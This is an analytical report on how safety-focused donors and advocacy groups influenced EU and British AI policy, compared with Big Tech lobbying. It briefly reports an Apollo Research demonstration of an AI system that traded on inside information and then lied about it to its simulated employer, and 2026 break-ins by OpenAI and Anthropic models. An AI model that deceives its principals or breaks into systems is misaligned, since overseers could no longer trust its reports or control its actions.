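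This is a partial match. The code is voluntary, and it does not give the outside evaluator the power FLI wanted in 2022 to certify a model or decide whether the company can release it. But the requirement goes further than the Act, which does not make outside testing compulsory. Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code, while Meta refused, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers* (2026).

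FLI's persistence may have helped, but developing the code involved nearly 1,000 participants, including companies. Leading AI companies had also accepted the principle early. Brakel and Uuk pointed out in 2023 that OpenAI and Anthropic both saw a need for independent audits before release. Lawmakers have much less reason to resist a rule, whoever else is asking for it, once the companies that would have to pay for it accept it in principle.

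### FLI's comments on the 2026 enforcement rules

The Commission's rules for inspecting general-purpose models and fining their providers are a clearer test of FLI's influence. The Commission published a draft in March 2026, took public comments for four weeks, and adopted the final rules on 20 July. The shorter period left less time for outside events to change the text, and the draft shows what the Commission intended before it heard from FLI.

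Uuk's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026), written for FLI, made seven recommendations. The table compares them with the final rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026).

| FLI's recommendation | Final rules | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter independence rules for outside evaluators, including public declarations of interest | Evaluators must declare interests; no ban on joining an AI company afterwards | Partial match |
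| Allow emergency measures at any stage | Allowed only before formal proceedings open | Failure |
| Protect the identity of businesses that complain | No specific protection | Failure |
| Set out when the Commission can impose repeated penalties for continuing breaches | Mentioned only in the rules on time limits | Failure |
| Publish summaries of evaluations and let outside groups submit evidence | Neither included | Failure |
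| Allow enough time for complex evaluations | No rule on their length | Failure |
| Give access to versions of a model without its safeguards | Not mentioned, but providers may not impose limits that "materially impede" an evaluation | Partial match at most |

The duty to declare interests is the most specific match in any of these documents. Uuk complained that the draft contained no such duty, although the Commission's own rules for its scientific panel did, and cited Article 10 of those rules. The final text adds the duty and refers to the same article. The Commission may well have acted on FLI's comment. But another respondent could have raised the gap, or the Commission's lawyers could have noticed it themselves, since the Commission had written the panel rules only a year earlier.

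FLI also wanted the rules to state that the Commission "shall" dismiss evaluators who lose their independence. Under the final rules, it "may" do so. AI companies can also object to an evaluator, and a well-founded objection can lead to dismissal, so a clause that looks like a concession to FLI is useful to the companies too.

Before making his recommendations, Uuk praised five features of the draft, including access to a model's internal workings and the power to order emergency measures. All five survived, but the Commission had written them before FLI commented, so counting them as FLI's successes would make a poor result look like a good one. FLI's support might have helped protect them from companies that wanted them removed, but that claim needs separate evidence.

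The proposals on independence focus on evaluators' ties to AI companies. They would cover industry research funding, advisory board seats and access to computing power, but not grants from philanthropic donors. FLI also encouraged the Commission to fund independent evaluation organisations, several of which have received grants from safety-focused donors. It makes sense to worry more about companies, because an evaluator's findings can cost them a great deal of money. Even so, declarations that covered all major funders would answer one of the critics' complaints with little extra effort.

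Other respondents also had partial successes. AI & Partners, a business association in the Netherlands, objected to the draft's reference to "all levels of access granted to employees" and asked that access be necessary and proportionate to the aims of an evaluation. The Commission kept the phrase about employees but added that access must be "appropriate to the objectives of the evaluation". It also raised the minimum time for companies to answer its preliminary findings from 14 days to 21, which FLI had not recommended.

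## Donor-funded groups in British AI policy

The British government did a great deal about AI after 2022 without passing a law on it. Ministers can appoint advisers, choose the subject of a summit or set up a testing institute within months, without legislation. A group can influence such a government in three ways that are easy to confuse. It has access if officials listen to it or hire its people. It has shaped the agenda if it causes the government to take up its concerns. It has changed the law only if companies must now do something they could previously refuse to do.

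### The Politico investigation

In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper that treated AI mainly as an economic opportunity and proposed no new regulator. By the end of June the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced a global summit on AI safety and put Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, in charge of a £100 million taskforce. Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that spring that companies should slow their race towards "God-like AI". The government later named the body the Frontier AI Taskforce, using "frontier" to mean the most capable models.

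That September, Laurie Clarke offered an explanation for the change in a Politico article, "How Silicon Valley doomers are shaping Rishi Sunak's AI plans". Clarke linked Sunak's new interest in safety to effective altruism and to people in the technology industry who feared a catastrophe, and raised concerns about the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an American non-profit working with the taskforce. (ARC's model-testing team later became METR, which the European Commission hired to work on loss of control.) Critics went on citing the article. AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, for example, uses it to support the claim that worries about existential risk have often eclipsed the harms that AI companies already cause.

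Sunak had other reasons to change course. When he announced the summit, policymakers were "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023). Hundreds of scientists and executives had just signed the one-sentence statement on extinction, and governments were still working out how to respond to ChatGPT. Sunak had also met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in May. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, so the donors may have affected British policy more through the statement than through anyone they funded in London. But no grant paid for the signatures of the company chiefs and leading scientists, which made the statement news.

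### The Citizens' study of the taskforce

In October 2023, shortly before the summit, The Citizens, a journalistic non-profit that works on democracy and disinformation, published a study of the taskforce's members. The study describes the taskforce as "riddled with conflicts of interest" and argues that Big Tech and effective altruism together explain why distant risks dominated the summit. Byline Times reported the findings in *Inside the UK's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Taskforce*.

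The Citizens assembled its case from public material, such as donors' websites, company announcements and earlier press reports. It examined four people.

| Person | Role | Company ties | Ties to effective altruism and its donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matt Clifford | Vice-chair of the advisory board; Sunak's joint representative for the summit | Co-founded Entrepreneur First, whose investors include two founders of DeepMind | None given |
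| Yoshua Bengio | Advisory board | Google gave his institute, Mila, $10 million in three grants from 2016; he advised the software company ServiceNow | Open Philanthropy gave Mila $2.4 million |
| Paul Christiano | Advisory board | Worked at OpenAI until 2021 | Advised Open Philanthropy; co-founded ARC, which received money from donors linked to the movement |
| David Krueger | Researcher | None given | About $2.3 million in grants; mentored for 80,000 Hours |

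The first two cases mostly involve companies. Clifford is linked to DeepMind through venture capital, and neither version of the study connects him to a philanthropic donor. Google gave Mila three or four times as much as Open Philanthropy did, depending on whether the Google figures are in Canadian dollars. If these ties affected British policy, they probably benefited Google and other technology companies, and Coefficient Giving's money is irrelevant.

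Counting ties to companies and ties to donors together makes the taskforce look more compromised, but makes it less clear who influenced it. A company might want ministers to worry about distant dangers and leave its current products alone, as The Citizens suggests. A donor who expects a catastrophe wants strict rules for the same company's next model. Both could push a summit to focus on distant dangers, but they would probably disagree about what should follow it. A study of people's backgrounds cannot show which of them had more influence.

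Krueger is the clearest case of donor funding. The Citizens lists two Open Philanthropy grants worth $1.25 million together, and $880,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The Long-Term Future Fund gave another $200,000, and the EA Foundation Fund $10,000. More than a third of the total came through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main funder, Tallinn, is Estonian, so even here the money is only partly American. Byline Times writes that Krueger "personally" received the money, which is probably misleading, since research grants usually pay for students, staff and computing. But a researcher can come to depend on a few like-minded donors without profiting personally.

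Christiano's ties are older and more complicated. In 2017, when Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million, Christiano was working for OpenAI, advising Open Philanthropy and sharing a house with its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. By 2023 Karnofsky was advising ARC. For the 2017 grant, The Citizens links to the "relationship disclosures" section of Open Philanthropy's own grant page. Open Philanthropy had therefore published the connection itself, which weakens any suggestion of secrecy but not the charge that a very small group was funding and advising itself.

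The government's technology department did not respond when The Citizens asked whether Christiano still had a financial interest in OpenAI, or what its conflict-of-interest policy meant in practice. The taskforce had promised in its first progress report that all appointments would follow the department's normal policy. According to a press release on 18 October, Hogarth and the department were responsible for handling his own conflicts as chair, but the release did not mention the other members. Outsiders could not check whether the policy worked.

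The study also leaves out most of the advisory board. The progress report listed the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, a deputy national security adviser, the government's chief scientific adviser for national security and a senior doctor. Security officials have reasons to worry about cyberattacks and biological weapons that don't depend on donor funding. Only two of the four people The Citizens chose, Christiano and Krueger, had well-documented places in the effective altruism movement. Two people with technical expertise can still have a lot of influence in a new body, especially as Krueger was one of only two expert researchers it listed at the time.

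### Advice and secondments

The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the think tank that Tallinn and later Open Philanthropy supported, worked more like a conventional policy adviser than the taskforce, which recruited people for their technical knowledge. In June 2021 the Centre published *Future Proof*, a report on extreme risks written with Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and co-founder of effective altruism. The report recommended that the government bring in more technical AI expertise and appoint a chief risk officer.

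Three months later, in its National AI Strategy, the government promised to take seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence", meaning human-level AI whose aims differ from people's. Very few governments were writing such things in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, so the sentence is a stronger sign of the safety network's effect on Britain than anything at the summit. But it committed the government to very little, and it is hard to credit to one group. The strategy doesn't identify who proposed the wording, and DeepMind, based in London, had been discussing the same problem for years.

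Some people from donor-funded institutes went to work in government. Markus Anderljung of GovAI worked on secondment at the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates policy for the prime minister. Jade Leung helped found GovAI, worked at OpenAI, and then became chief technology officer of the AI Safety Institute. In 2025 she became the prime minister's adviser on AI. Her career illustrates the difficulty with The Citizens' approach, because critics of donors and critics of companies could both cite it as evidence.

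Secondments give a group more access than meetings do. A secondee sees drafts early, learns which official decides what, and can suggest wording before a minister has taken a public position. The secondee also has to work on the department's priorities, under its managers, and the institute may learn more about government than it teaches officials.

### The summit agenda

The Bletchley summit, in November 2023, put catastrophic risk at the centre of British policy. Two weeks earlier, *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (Milligan and Deutsch, 2023) reported that Sunak was pressing other governments to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic harm". He largely succeeded, and the declaration signed by 28 countries and the EU warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. It also mentions bias, privacy and fairness, but more briefly.

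Donor-funded groups were well represented. The government's list of attendees includes the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, GovAI, ARC, FLI and Open Philanthropy itself. Apollo Research, which had received money from Tallinn that year, demonstrated an AI system that traded shares on inside information and then denied it to its simulated employer. Such demonstrations could reach ministers who would not read a technical paper.

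The list also includes the AI Now Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute, the Algorithmic Justice League and Mozilla, all of which put more weight on present harms. The summit gave both camps access, but its agenda favoured one of them. Sunak had picked the topic before the guests came, when he announced a summit on safety in June.

At the summit Sunak also turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth as chair. This gave the state a lasting body with its own staff to test advanced models, but the institute had no legal power to inspect a model or delay its release. It relied on OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind to keep their promise to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models. Sunak accepted the safety movement's account of the danger but not that it called for a law, and he said a few days before the summit that Britain would not rush to regulate.

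### The new name and the Paris declaration

The Labour government that took office in July 2024 kept the institute, and in February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

The change was less of a defeat for the safety movement than it first appeared. Although the institute's name no longer included "safety", the movement's preferred word, weapons and cyberattacks were already among the movement's main concerns, and the subject Kyle explicitly set aside mattered to rights-based groups. The new emphasis on crime came from neither camp. Ordinary politics seems a better explanation, since a government that wanted investment and good relations with the Trump administration would find "security" easier to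 defend than "safety".

The same month, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, which called for inclusive and sustainable AI. The British government said the text lacked practical detail on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The refusal broke with the diplomacy of Bletchley, but it is weak evidence about the donors' standing, because people worried about catastrophe also had little reason to like the text. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the summit a missed opportunity.

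Labour's promise of a law is a better test of whether the safety network controlled British policy. Its 2024 manifesto pledged binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the aim in softer language, but no such bill followed. A network with that much control would have been expected to secure the bill, since the governing party had already promised it and had a large majority. Pressure from the AI companies and the wish for American investment worked against it.

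### ControlAI's campaign in Parliament

ControlAI, an advocacy group, tried to revive the promise through backbenchers. It campaigns to prevent the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Its staff brief legislators one at a time and ask each to sign a short public statement.

The fullest account of the campaign is a study that a user called lgonza and a co-author posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. According to the study, ControlAI started in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and had 125 signatories 16 months later. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff, out of a total of 9 to 15, did the work. They held more than 160 meetings, and nearly half of the politicians who had not already supported the cause signed after one.

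Both authors belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and that ControlAI staff helped to found. ControlAI also supplied much of the data and commented on a draft. The authors disclose all this and invite criticism. They conclude that giving ControlAI more money for this work would be among the most cost-effective ways to reduce extinction risk from AI, so their study is in part an appeal to donors. The signature count is easy to trust because the signatories are public, but the judgement that the campaign was among the fastest in recent British politics calls for more caution.

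The paper compares ControlAI with eight other campaigns. Zero Hour, which wants a new climate law, won the support of 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI won 125 supporters in 16 months, or 94 a year. But Zero Hour's total covers only Westminster, and ControlAI's rate falls to about 70 a year without devolved politicians, which is still impressive for three people. The People's Pledge, a campaign for a referendum on EU membership, signed up MPs faster than ControlAI, with 87 in 12 months compared with about 46 in 16. The paper notes that the People's Pledge had a wealthy chairman, an early signature from Boris Johnson and a public that already favoured a referendum.

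The campaigns also asked for different commitments. ControlAI's statement makes a strong claim for a politician to endorse, that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", but it asks Britain to keep its existing promise of binding regulation. A Labour MP could support that request without departing from the manifesto. The study rates the request as a "high" commitment, but the signatures are little evidence of how many of these politicians would vote against their own party for a particular clause.

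The study also does not establish that American donors support ControlAI, because it does not name the organisation's funders. Britain's lobbying register would not reveal them either, since ControlAI does its own lobbying. ControlAI shares the safety-focused donors' main worry, but that is not evidence that they fund it. Without grant records or accounts that identify ControlAI's funders, the campaign is evidence of what safety advocates can do in Parliament, but not of what American philanthropy has achieved there.

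Donor-funded researchers had entered government through appointments and secondments, while ControlAI mainly lobbied backbenchers. The study records a briefing for the prime minister's office but almost no meetings with ministers. Backbenchers can raise a subject and propose amendments, but they seldom change a bill that the government doesn't want changed.

### What amendment NC12 would have done

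On 18 March 2026 the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed adding new clause 12 (NC12) to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. ControlAI's role was public. Its *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes how the group worked with Sobel on the proposal, and Computer Weekly named the group as a backer.

The clause would have allowed regulations giving the technology secretary "last-resort powers" to shut down a data centre or an AI system running in one. Under the full text, in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), the powers could be used only if an AI system had caused or contributed to a security or operational failure in an important computer network, and the failure posed a catastrophic risk. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven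 days of an order, and operators could appeal to the High Court.

Operators would also have to prepare by installing the necessary equipment, setting up secure communications with the minister and holding regular emergency exercises. This was probably the most useful part, because a power to order a shutdown achieves little if a data centre cannot carry one out safely.

ControlAI overstated NC12 when it announced that the clause could be the first law to define superintelligence. The words ControlAI quotes come from a list of dangers for the government to cover in a report every six months. They describe AI that could escape human control, endanger the country and destabilise relations between states. The clause mentions "superintelligent AI" only as one example of such AI and does not define it.

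The Commons debated the clause on 16 June 2026. The minister, Kanishka Narayan, replied that the bill already let the government direct a regulated organisation when a compromised network threatened national security. He said this could mean making an organisation "cease using and isolate an AI model" (Hansard, 2026). That answered part of Sobel's case, but not his points about equipment and rehearsals. NC12 never came to a vote, so it is impossible to know how many of ControlAI's signatories in the Commons would have backed it against the government. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* lists the three proposals that did come to a vote, all of which the government defeated by at least 84 votes.

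### The clause in the Lords and the government's own amendment

Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, revived the idea in the House of Lords that August. His version, in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), extended the duties from data centres to companies that deploy AI on a large scale and set a maximum prison sentence of two years for failing to comply. ControlAI backed this proposal too, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. But Clement-Jones was interested in AI long before the campaign began, having chaired a Lords committee on the subject in 2017 and 2018.

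The government rejected the kill switch in September. It argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere or someone abroad developed a similar one, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report. The argument has some force for a model that attacks British networks from another country, but it is weaker when the system causing the damage runs in a British data centre, which is the case NC12 was written for.

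Within weeks, ministers moved some way towards regulation by another route. On 12 October, the Cabinet Office announced a package of measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). According to Muncaster's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (2026), these included changes to legislation and new arrangements for responding to incidents. A week later, the government proposed its own AI amendment to the cyber bill.

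Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes that amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, with consultation and detailed regulations to follow. In the opinion article *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, Smith (2026) calls it a very broad power to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their systems, make them run their own tests and punish those that refuse. The law could cover a developer as a "critical supplier" if, for instance, an energy company used its model. Both descriptions of the amendment could be accurate, since a broadly worded power may have a modest official purpose.

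ControlAI could reasonably welcome the amendment as a step towards the binding regulation its signatories had asked for, but it is much harder to show that its campaign caused the change. The government had rejected the shutdown power, with advance preparations, that ControlAI helped to draft, and chose inspection and testing instead. Many other people had been demanding action on AI more generally. *UK cyber bill ignores threats from AI, lawmakers warn* (Howse, 2026) reported that senior parliamentarians complained in a July debate that the bill had an "AI-shaped hole in it". Baroness Kidron, best known for her work on children's online safety, had proposed an amendment to find out whether the bill covered chatbots. That summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models also gave ministers a strong reason to act, regardless of lobbying. ControlAI may have made MPs and peers more ready to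 respond to those incidents.

An opponent of new powers over AI developers also drew on research from GovAI, an institute that Open Philanthropy had funded for years. In arguing against the amendment, Smith cites a GovAI finding that companies delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. Smith uses these figures as evidence that regulation already slows access to the best models. A donor that wanted only arguments for regulation would have had little reason to pay for such a study.

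The Commons considered the Lords' changes to the bill on 24 November 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reported that the bill was still going through Parliament four days later. Even if the AI amendment becomes law, much of its effect will depend on the detailed regulations, which companies can argue over again during the consultation.

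## Money and meetings compared with industry and other foundations

Defenders of the safety-focused donors point out that technology companies lobby on a far larger scale. This is correct and can be checked against declared budgets and published meetings, but the size of the gap depends a lot on what one counts.

### Lobbying budgets in Brussels

The newest budget figures are in *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), by the German campaign group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory. In May 2026 the two groups searched the EU Transparency Register for companies and trade associations that declared at least €1 million a year. The 23 biggest in technology declared a total of €73 million, 58% more than in 2020. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) puts the whole technology sector, including smaller spenders, at about €151 million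 in 2025. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* gives €97 million for 2021.

FLI voluntarily declared €446,619 for 2024. The figure covers staff salaries and a consultancy, Dentons Global Advisors, according to Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Lobbying Spend*.

The table compares FLI's figure with the companies' latest declarations. Google's budget comes from a Financial Times analysis that Kitson (2026) summarises in *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm*.

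| Lobbyist | Declared yearly spending | Multiple of FLI's spending | Share of its budget that would equal FLI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | €10 million or more | 22 | 4.5% |
| Amazon | €9 million | 20 | 5.0% |
| Apple | €8 million | 18 | 5.6% |
| Microsoft | €7 million | 16 | 6.4% |
| Google | €4.5 million | 10 | 9.9% |
| These five together | €38.5 million | 86 | 1.2% |
| 23 biggest technology lobbyists | €73 million | 163 | 0.6% |
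| Whole technology sector | €151 million | 338 | 0.3% |

The multiples exaggerate the gap on AI, because companies also lobby on privacy, competition, online content and data centres, while FLI's Brussels work is almost all about AI. The last column allows for this. Meta would match FLI by spending 4.5% of its budget on AI. It almost certainly spends more, since AI was the most lobbied digital topic in the first half of 2025, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025). If the five companies spent a quarter of their money on AI, they would outspend FLI about 22 times rather than 86.

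Brussels has other donor-funded groups besides FLI. The Future Society had two full-time posts in 2023, and several smaller groups follow the AI Act. But Google spends about as much as ten groups of FLI's size would.

All these numbers are rough. Companies report their spending in bands, and LobbyControl used the bottom of each band, so its totals are probably too low. It also suspects many companies of under-reporting. Yet when the two campaign groups complained about suspicious entries in 2025, most of the corrections were downward. Registrants added €2.5 million to their budgets and cut €23.1 million, and entries worth another €22.2 million disappeared. In the 2026 data, the implausibly large entries came from little-known organisations without a Brussels office, and LobbyControl left them out, so the figures for Meta or Microsoft are unlikely to be badly inflated.

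The gap in staff is similar in size. The technology sector had 890 full-time lobbyists in 2025, up from 699 in 2023, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. FLI had 3.25. The sector's declared spending is about €170,000 per lobbyist and FLI's is about €137,000, which suggests that both sides are measuring roughly the same thing.

### Meetings with the Commission and Parliament

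Industry had 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023, according to the best-known figure on access. Corporate Europe Observatory cited it in *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act*, a statement published as negotiators met that December. The figure is based on the group's longer study, *Byte by byte*, which counted 84 meetings with companies and trade associations (ten of them with Google), 12 with civil society and one with an academic or research institute, out of 97 in total.

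Corporate Europe Observatory also counted 277 meetings on AI that MEPs had registered by 12 October 2023. Two-thirds were with industry and a tenth with civil society. Industry's share had been 56% between 2019 and 2022. The researchers searched the meeting records for "AI" or a similar phrase in any language, so they would have missed a meeting about the AI Act that an MEP had listed as "digital policy".

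Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, depends on foundations itself. Its donors have included the Open Society Foundations, the American grantmaker founded by George Soros. Anyone can check its counts against the public records they come from, so its funding is no reason to doubt them. Its judgements about what the meetings achieved warrant more caution.

Companies also disagreed with one another about the Act. In October 2023 Microsoft told governments that it should cover only the most capable foundation models, while Google wanted negotiators to reject a special tier for them. Smaller European firms that build on other companies' models stood to gain if the law put the duties on the developers of those models. The 84 meetings therefore included companies that wanted different things, and perhaps some that agreed with FLI.

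The 12 civil society meetings matter more for judging the donors. The Future Society had three calls about the AI Act with commissioners' staff in October and November 2023. If all three took place before the count ended, this donor-funded group with two full-time posts had a quarter of civil society's senior meetings on AI. Google had ten meetings, only about three times as many, while the gap in money was much larger. Safety-focused groups could therefore be tiny compared with industry and still take up a large share of the little time officials gave to groups outside it.

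More recent counts cover all subjects, not just AI. Since the 2024 European election, Google has had 302 meetings with the Commission and MEPs, Apple 257 and Amazon 239, according to *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026), a Swedish report on the Financial Times analysis. Kitson reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were among the American companies with the most Commission meetings between 2025 and September 2026.

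Kergueno's *New data, more corporate access* (2025), written for the campaign group Transparency International EU, found that civil society had 16% of the Commission's meetings in the first four months of its new term. Civil society's 12% share of senior meetings on AI in 2023 was therefore low but not very unusual for Brussels. Kergueno warns that "access does not equal legislative impact", which applies equally to Google's 302 meetings and The Future Society's handful.

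### How companies shaped the code of practice

A case study shows more about how lobbying works than totals of money and meetings do. In spring 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl investigated the drafting of the code of practice for general-purpose models. They interviewed participants, some anonymously, and obtained confidential papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

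Google had complained to the Commission that January that other participants heavily outnumbered model developers. Google was right about the numbers. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that nearly 400 organisations were involved, of which only a little over 30 seem to have been model providers. But those providers had their own workshops with the experts who chaired the drafting groups. The other organisations could not attend, and participants said they never received the minutes the organisers had promised.

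Everyone else took part in large online meetings. They submitted questions beforehand on a platform where others could upvote them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular questions. During the meetings they could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Civil society groups got their own workshop after the third draft. According to one participant, officials told them then that only minor changes were still possible.

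The study also covered the three consultancies that helped the AI Office run the process. One of them, Wavestone, had won a Microsoft partner award in 2024, and another, the Centre for European Policy Studies, had Google, Meta and Microsoft among its paying members. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the researchers consulted, said such ties were not automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. The consultants mostly organised meetings and summarised comments, according to insiders, but a summary can still affect which arguments the drafters notice.

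The study concluded that the companies had "successfully lobbied for a much weaker Code than could have been". Its best evidence concerns discrimination. The second draft split risks into "systemic" ones, which providers had to assess, and a less strict category for them to consider. Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask the drafters to move "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to that category, and the third draft did so. The third draft also softened copyright duties. Providers previously had to check the copyright status of data they got from others, but the new wording required only "reasonable efforts" to obtain information.

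These matches are more persuasive than most of FLI's. The request on discrimination was narrow, and the change came in the next draft. The companies also had a power that no donor-funded group has, because the code was voluntary and would be nearly worthless if they refused to sign it, as Meta's chief lobbyist threatened to do. Still, the chairs may have had their own reasons for the change, and the researchers did not have access to the chairs' internal discussions.

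The study appeared before the final code, so it cannot show who won overall. In 2023, Microsoft asked negotiators to delete references to independent experts from the rules on foundation models, yet the final code required outside evaluation, and Microsoft signed it. A non-profit representative told the researchers that companies had resisted outside evaluation, but that this was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright". The companies' greater concern about copyright may help explain how FLI got much of what it wanted on testing despite being so heavily outspent.

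The safety-focused groups appear in this study as critics of the companies. It quotes Jimmy Farrell of Pour Demain and FLI's Risto Uuk, who said the Commission's attempts to be friendly to business were "disproportionately benefiting Big Tech". *Byte by byte* had also relied on research by The Future Society, though it argued that talk of existential risk was useful to technology companies. But the list of risks in the third draft suited the safety groups better than rights-based ones. Providers still had to assess the risk of losing human oversight, but no longer had to assess discrimination. The companies asked for that change, and nothing in the study suggests that safety groups did.

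### Ministers' meetings in Britain

For the Effective Altruism Forum study of ControlAI's campaign, lgonza and a co-author used British ministers' published diaries to count AI-related meetings with the AI industry or its supporters. They found 530 from October 2024 to December 2025. Of these, 314, or about five a week, were at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which leads on AI policy. By the study's count, the ratio of industry to other voices in the department's AI meetings was 8.7 to one. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, while everyone outside industry had 28 in total.

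Industry had most of the access, but the reported figures do not quite agree. If industry had 314 meetings and everyone else 28, the ratio would be 11.2 to one. The reported ratio may leave out some organisations, or count the people present instead of the meetings.

The comparison with ControlAI is much weaker. The study sets industry's 530 meetings against about one for ControlAI, which mostly briefed backbenchers. Published records do not cover companies' meetings with backbenchers, so nobody can make the same comparison in Parliament. The study, whose authors have ties to ControlAI, acknowledges that it is not comparing like with like and notes that meeting companies is part of a minister's job. An AI-related meeting may also not be about regulation, for example when a minister discusses a new data centre with Microsoft.

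The count also gives little information about American donors, because it groups organisations such as GovAI and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience with universities, unions and charities. Those two could have had several of the 28 meetings or none. The count leaves out secondments and advisory posts, through which donor-funded researchers got much of their access in Britain.

### American foundations and rights-based groups

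American foundations also finance the rights-based side of the debate, partly through the European AI & Society Fund. Three of them, the Open Society Foundations, the Mozilla Foundation and the Charles Stewart Mott Foundation, helped launch the fund in 2020, joined by European foundations such as Germany's Stiftung Mercator. Grantees include European Digital Rights, Access Now, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the European arm of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American non-profit.

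The fund had awarded €13.6 million by March 2026, a little over €2 million a year. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures had given GovAI alone at least $15.8 million by June 2025, probably a little more than the fund had given all its grantees. The £4 million grant to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience was worth about a third of the fund's total. The safety-focused donors look considerably richer on these figures, but the figures do not show which side had more to spend on lobbying, because foundations also give to rights-based groups directly and GovAI spends most of its money on research and training.

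The rights-based money has a clearer link to the AI Act than the safety-focused money. The European AI & Society Fund, which has American money, writes that it supported groups so that the public interest would be well represented as the EU developed the Act. It says it aims to help them "shape the AI debate, set the policy agenda, and secure accountability". None of the safety-focused grants to European and British groups listed earlier has a stated purpose that mentions the Act. Of the grantmakers on either side, the fund has therefore published the plainest statement of an intention to influence this law, though critics of effective altruism rarely mention the fund.

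The fund is open about what it wants, but because it pools donations, each donor's money is hard to trace. Its briefing on the digital omnibus gives one total, €13.6 million, for all 20 funders and all grantees, so readers cannot tell how much of it was American, or whether Mozilla's money went to a group in Brussels or one in Athens. A grantee's entry in the EU register would leave out the same information.

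The briefing also asks foundations for flexible, long-term funding, which amounts to general support. Staff from two grantees, European Digital Rights and the Ada Lovelace Institute, contributed to it. Its account of civil society's achievements is therefore partly an appeal for money, like FLI's newsletters and the study of ControlAI.

### What the counts leave out

A budget is a poor measure of expertise. According to NEWS.am, Politico's 2022 investigation found that most people thought FLI had been effective in Brussels, although its team there had only three members. An official who does not understand how companies adapt a general-purpose model may learn more from one clear paper than from many receptions. But money does buy the expertise to cover a whole law in detail, which a small group cannot do even if it does well on a few clauses. During the trilogue, Meta sent governments a 134-page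 document that set out the three institutions' texts side by side, with its own wording for dozens of provisions in a fourth column, while FLI's 2022 paper proposed wording for four.

Timing also matters. Of the 277 meetings that MEPs registered on AI in 2023, 225 came before Parliament's vote in June, and 67 were in March, when its negotiators were proposing duties for systems like ChatGPT. FLI had raised general-purpose AI in Parliament a year earlier, when it had much less competition for attention. Companies could also move quickly, as Microsoft did on 13 October 2023 when it sent governments a new position on the most capable models, four days before the press reported that negotiators were considering a separate tier for them. Corporate Europe Observatory takes this as proof that Microsoft had inside information. The Future Society was talking to commissioners' staff that autumn and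 may also have had inside information.

Counts of organisations can mislead because several may be repeating one message. In 2024 Meta coordinated an open letter called "EU needs AI", supposedly from European businesses. LobbyControl found that at least a third of the supporters worked for Meta, received its money or had a close partnership with it. Donor-funded groups can mislead in the same way, though less. An official who hears FLI, SaferAI and Pour Demain call for outside testing may think that three unconnected groups have reached the same view, when Tallinn has funded all three. The groups may hold that view sincerely, and shared donors do not guarantee agreement, since FLI and The Future Society disagreed about tiers in 2023. Rights-based groups also sign joint letters, and some signatories share funders. Any of these letters can be judged by how many signatories would have held the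 view without the shared funding.

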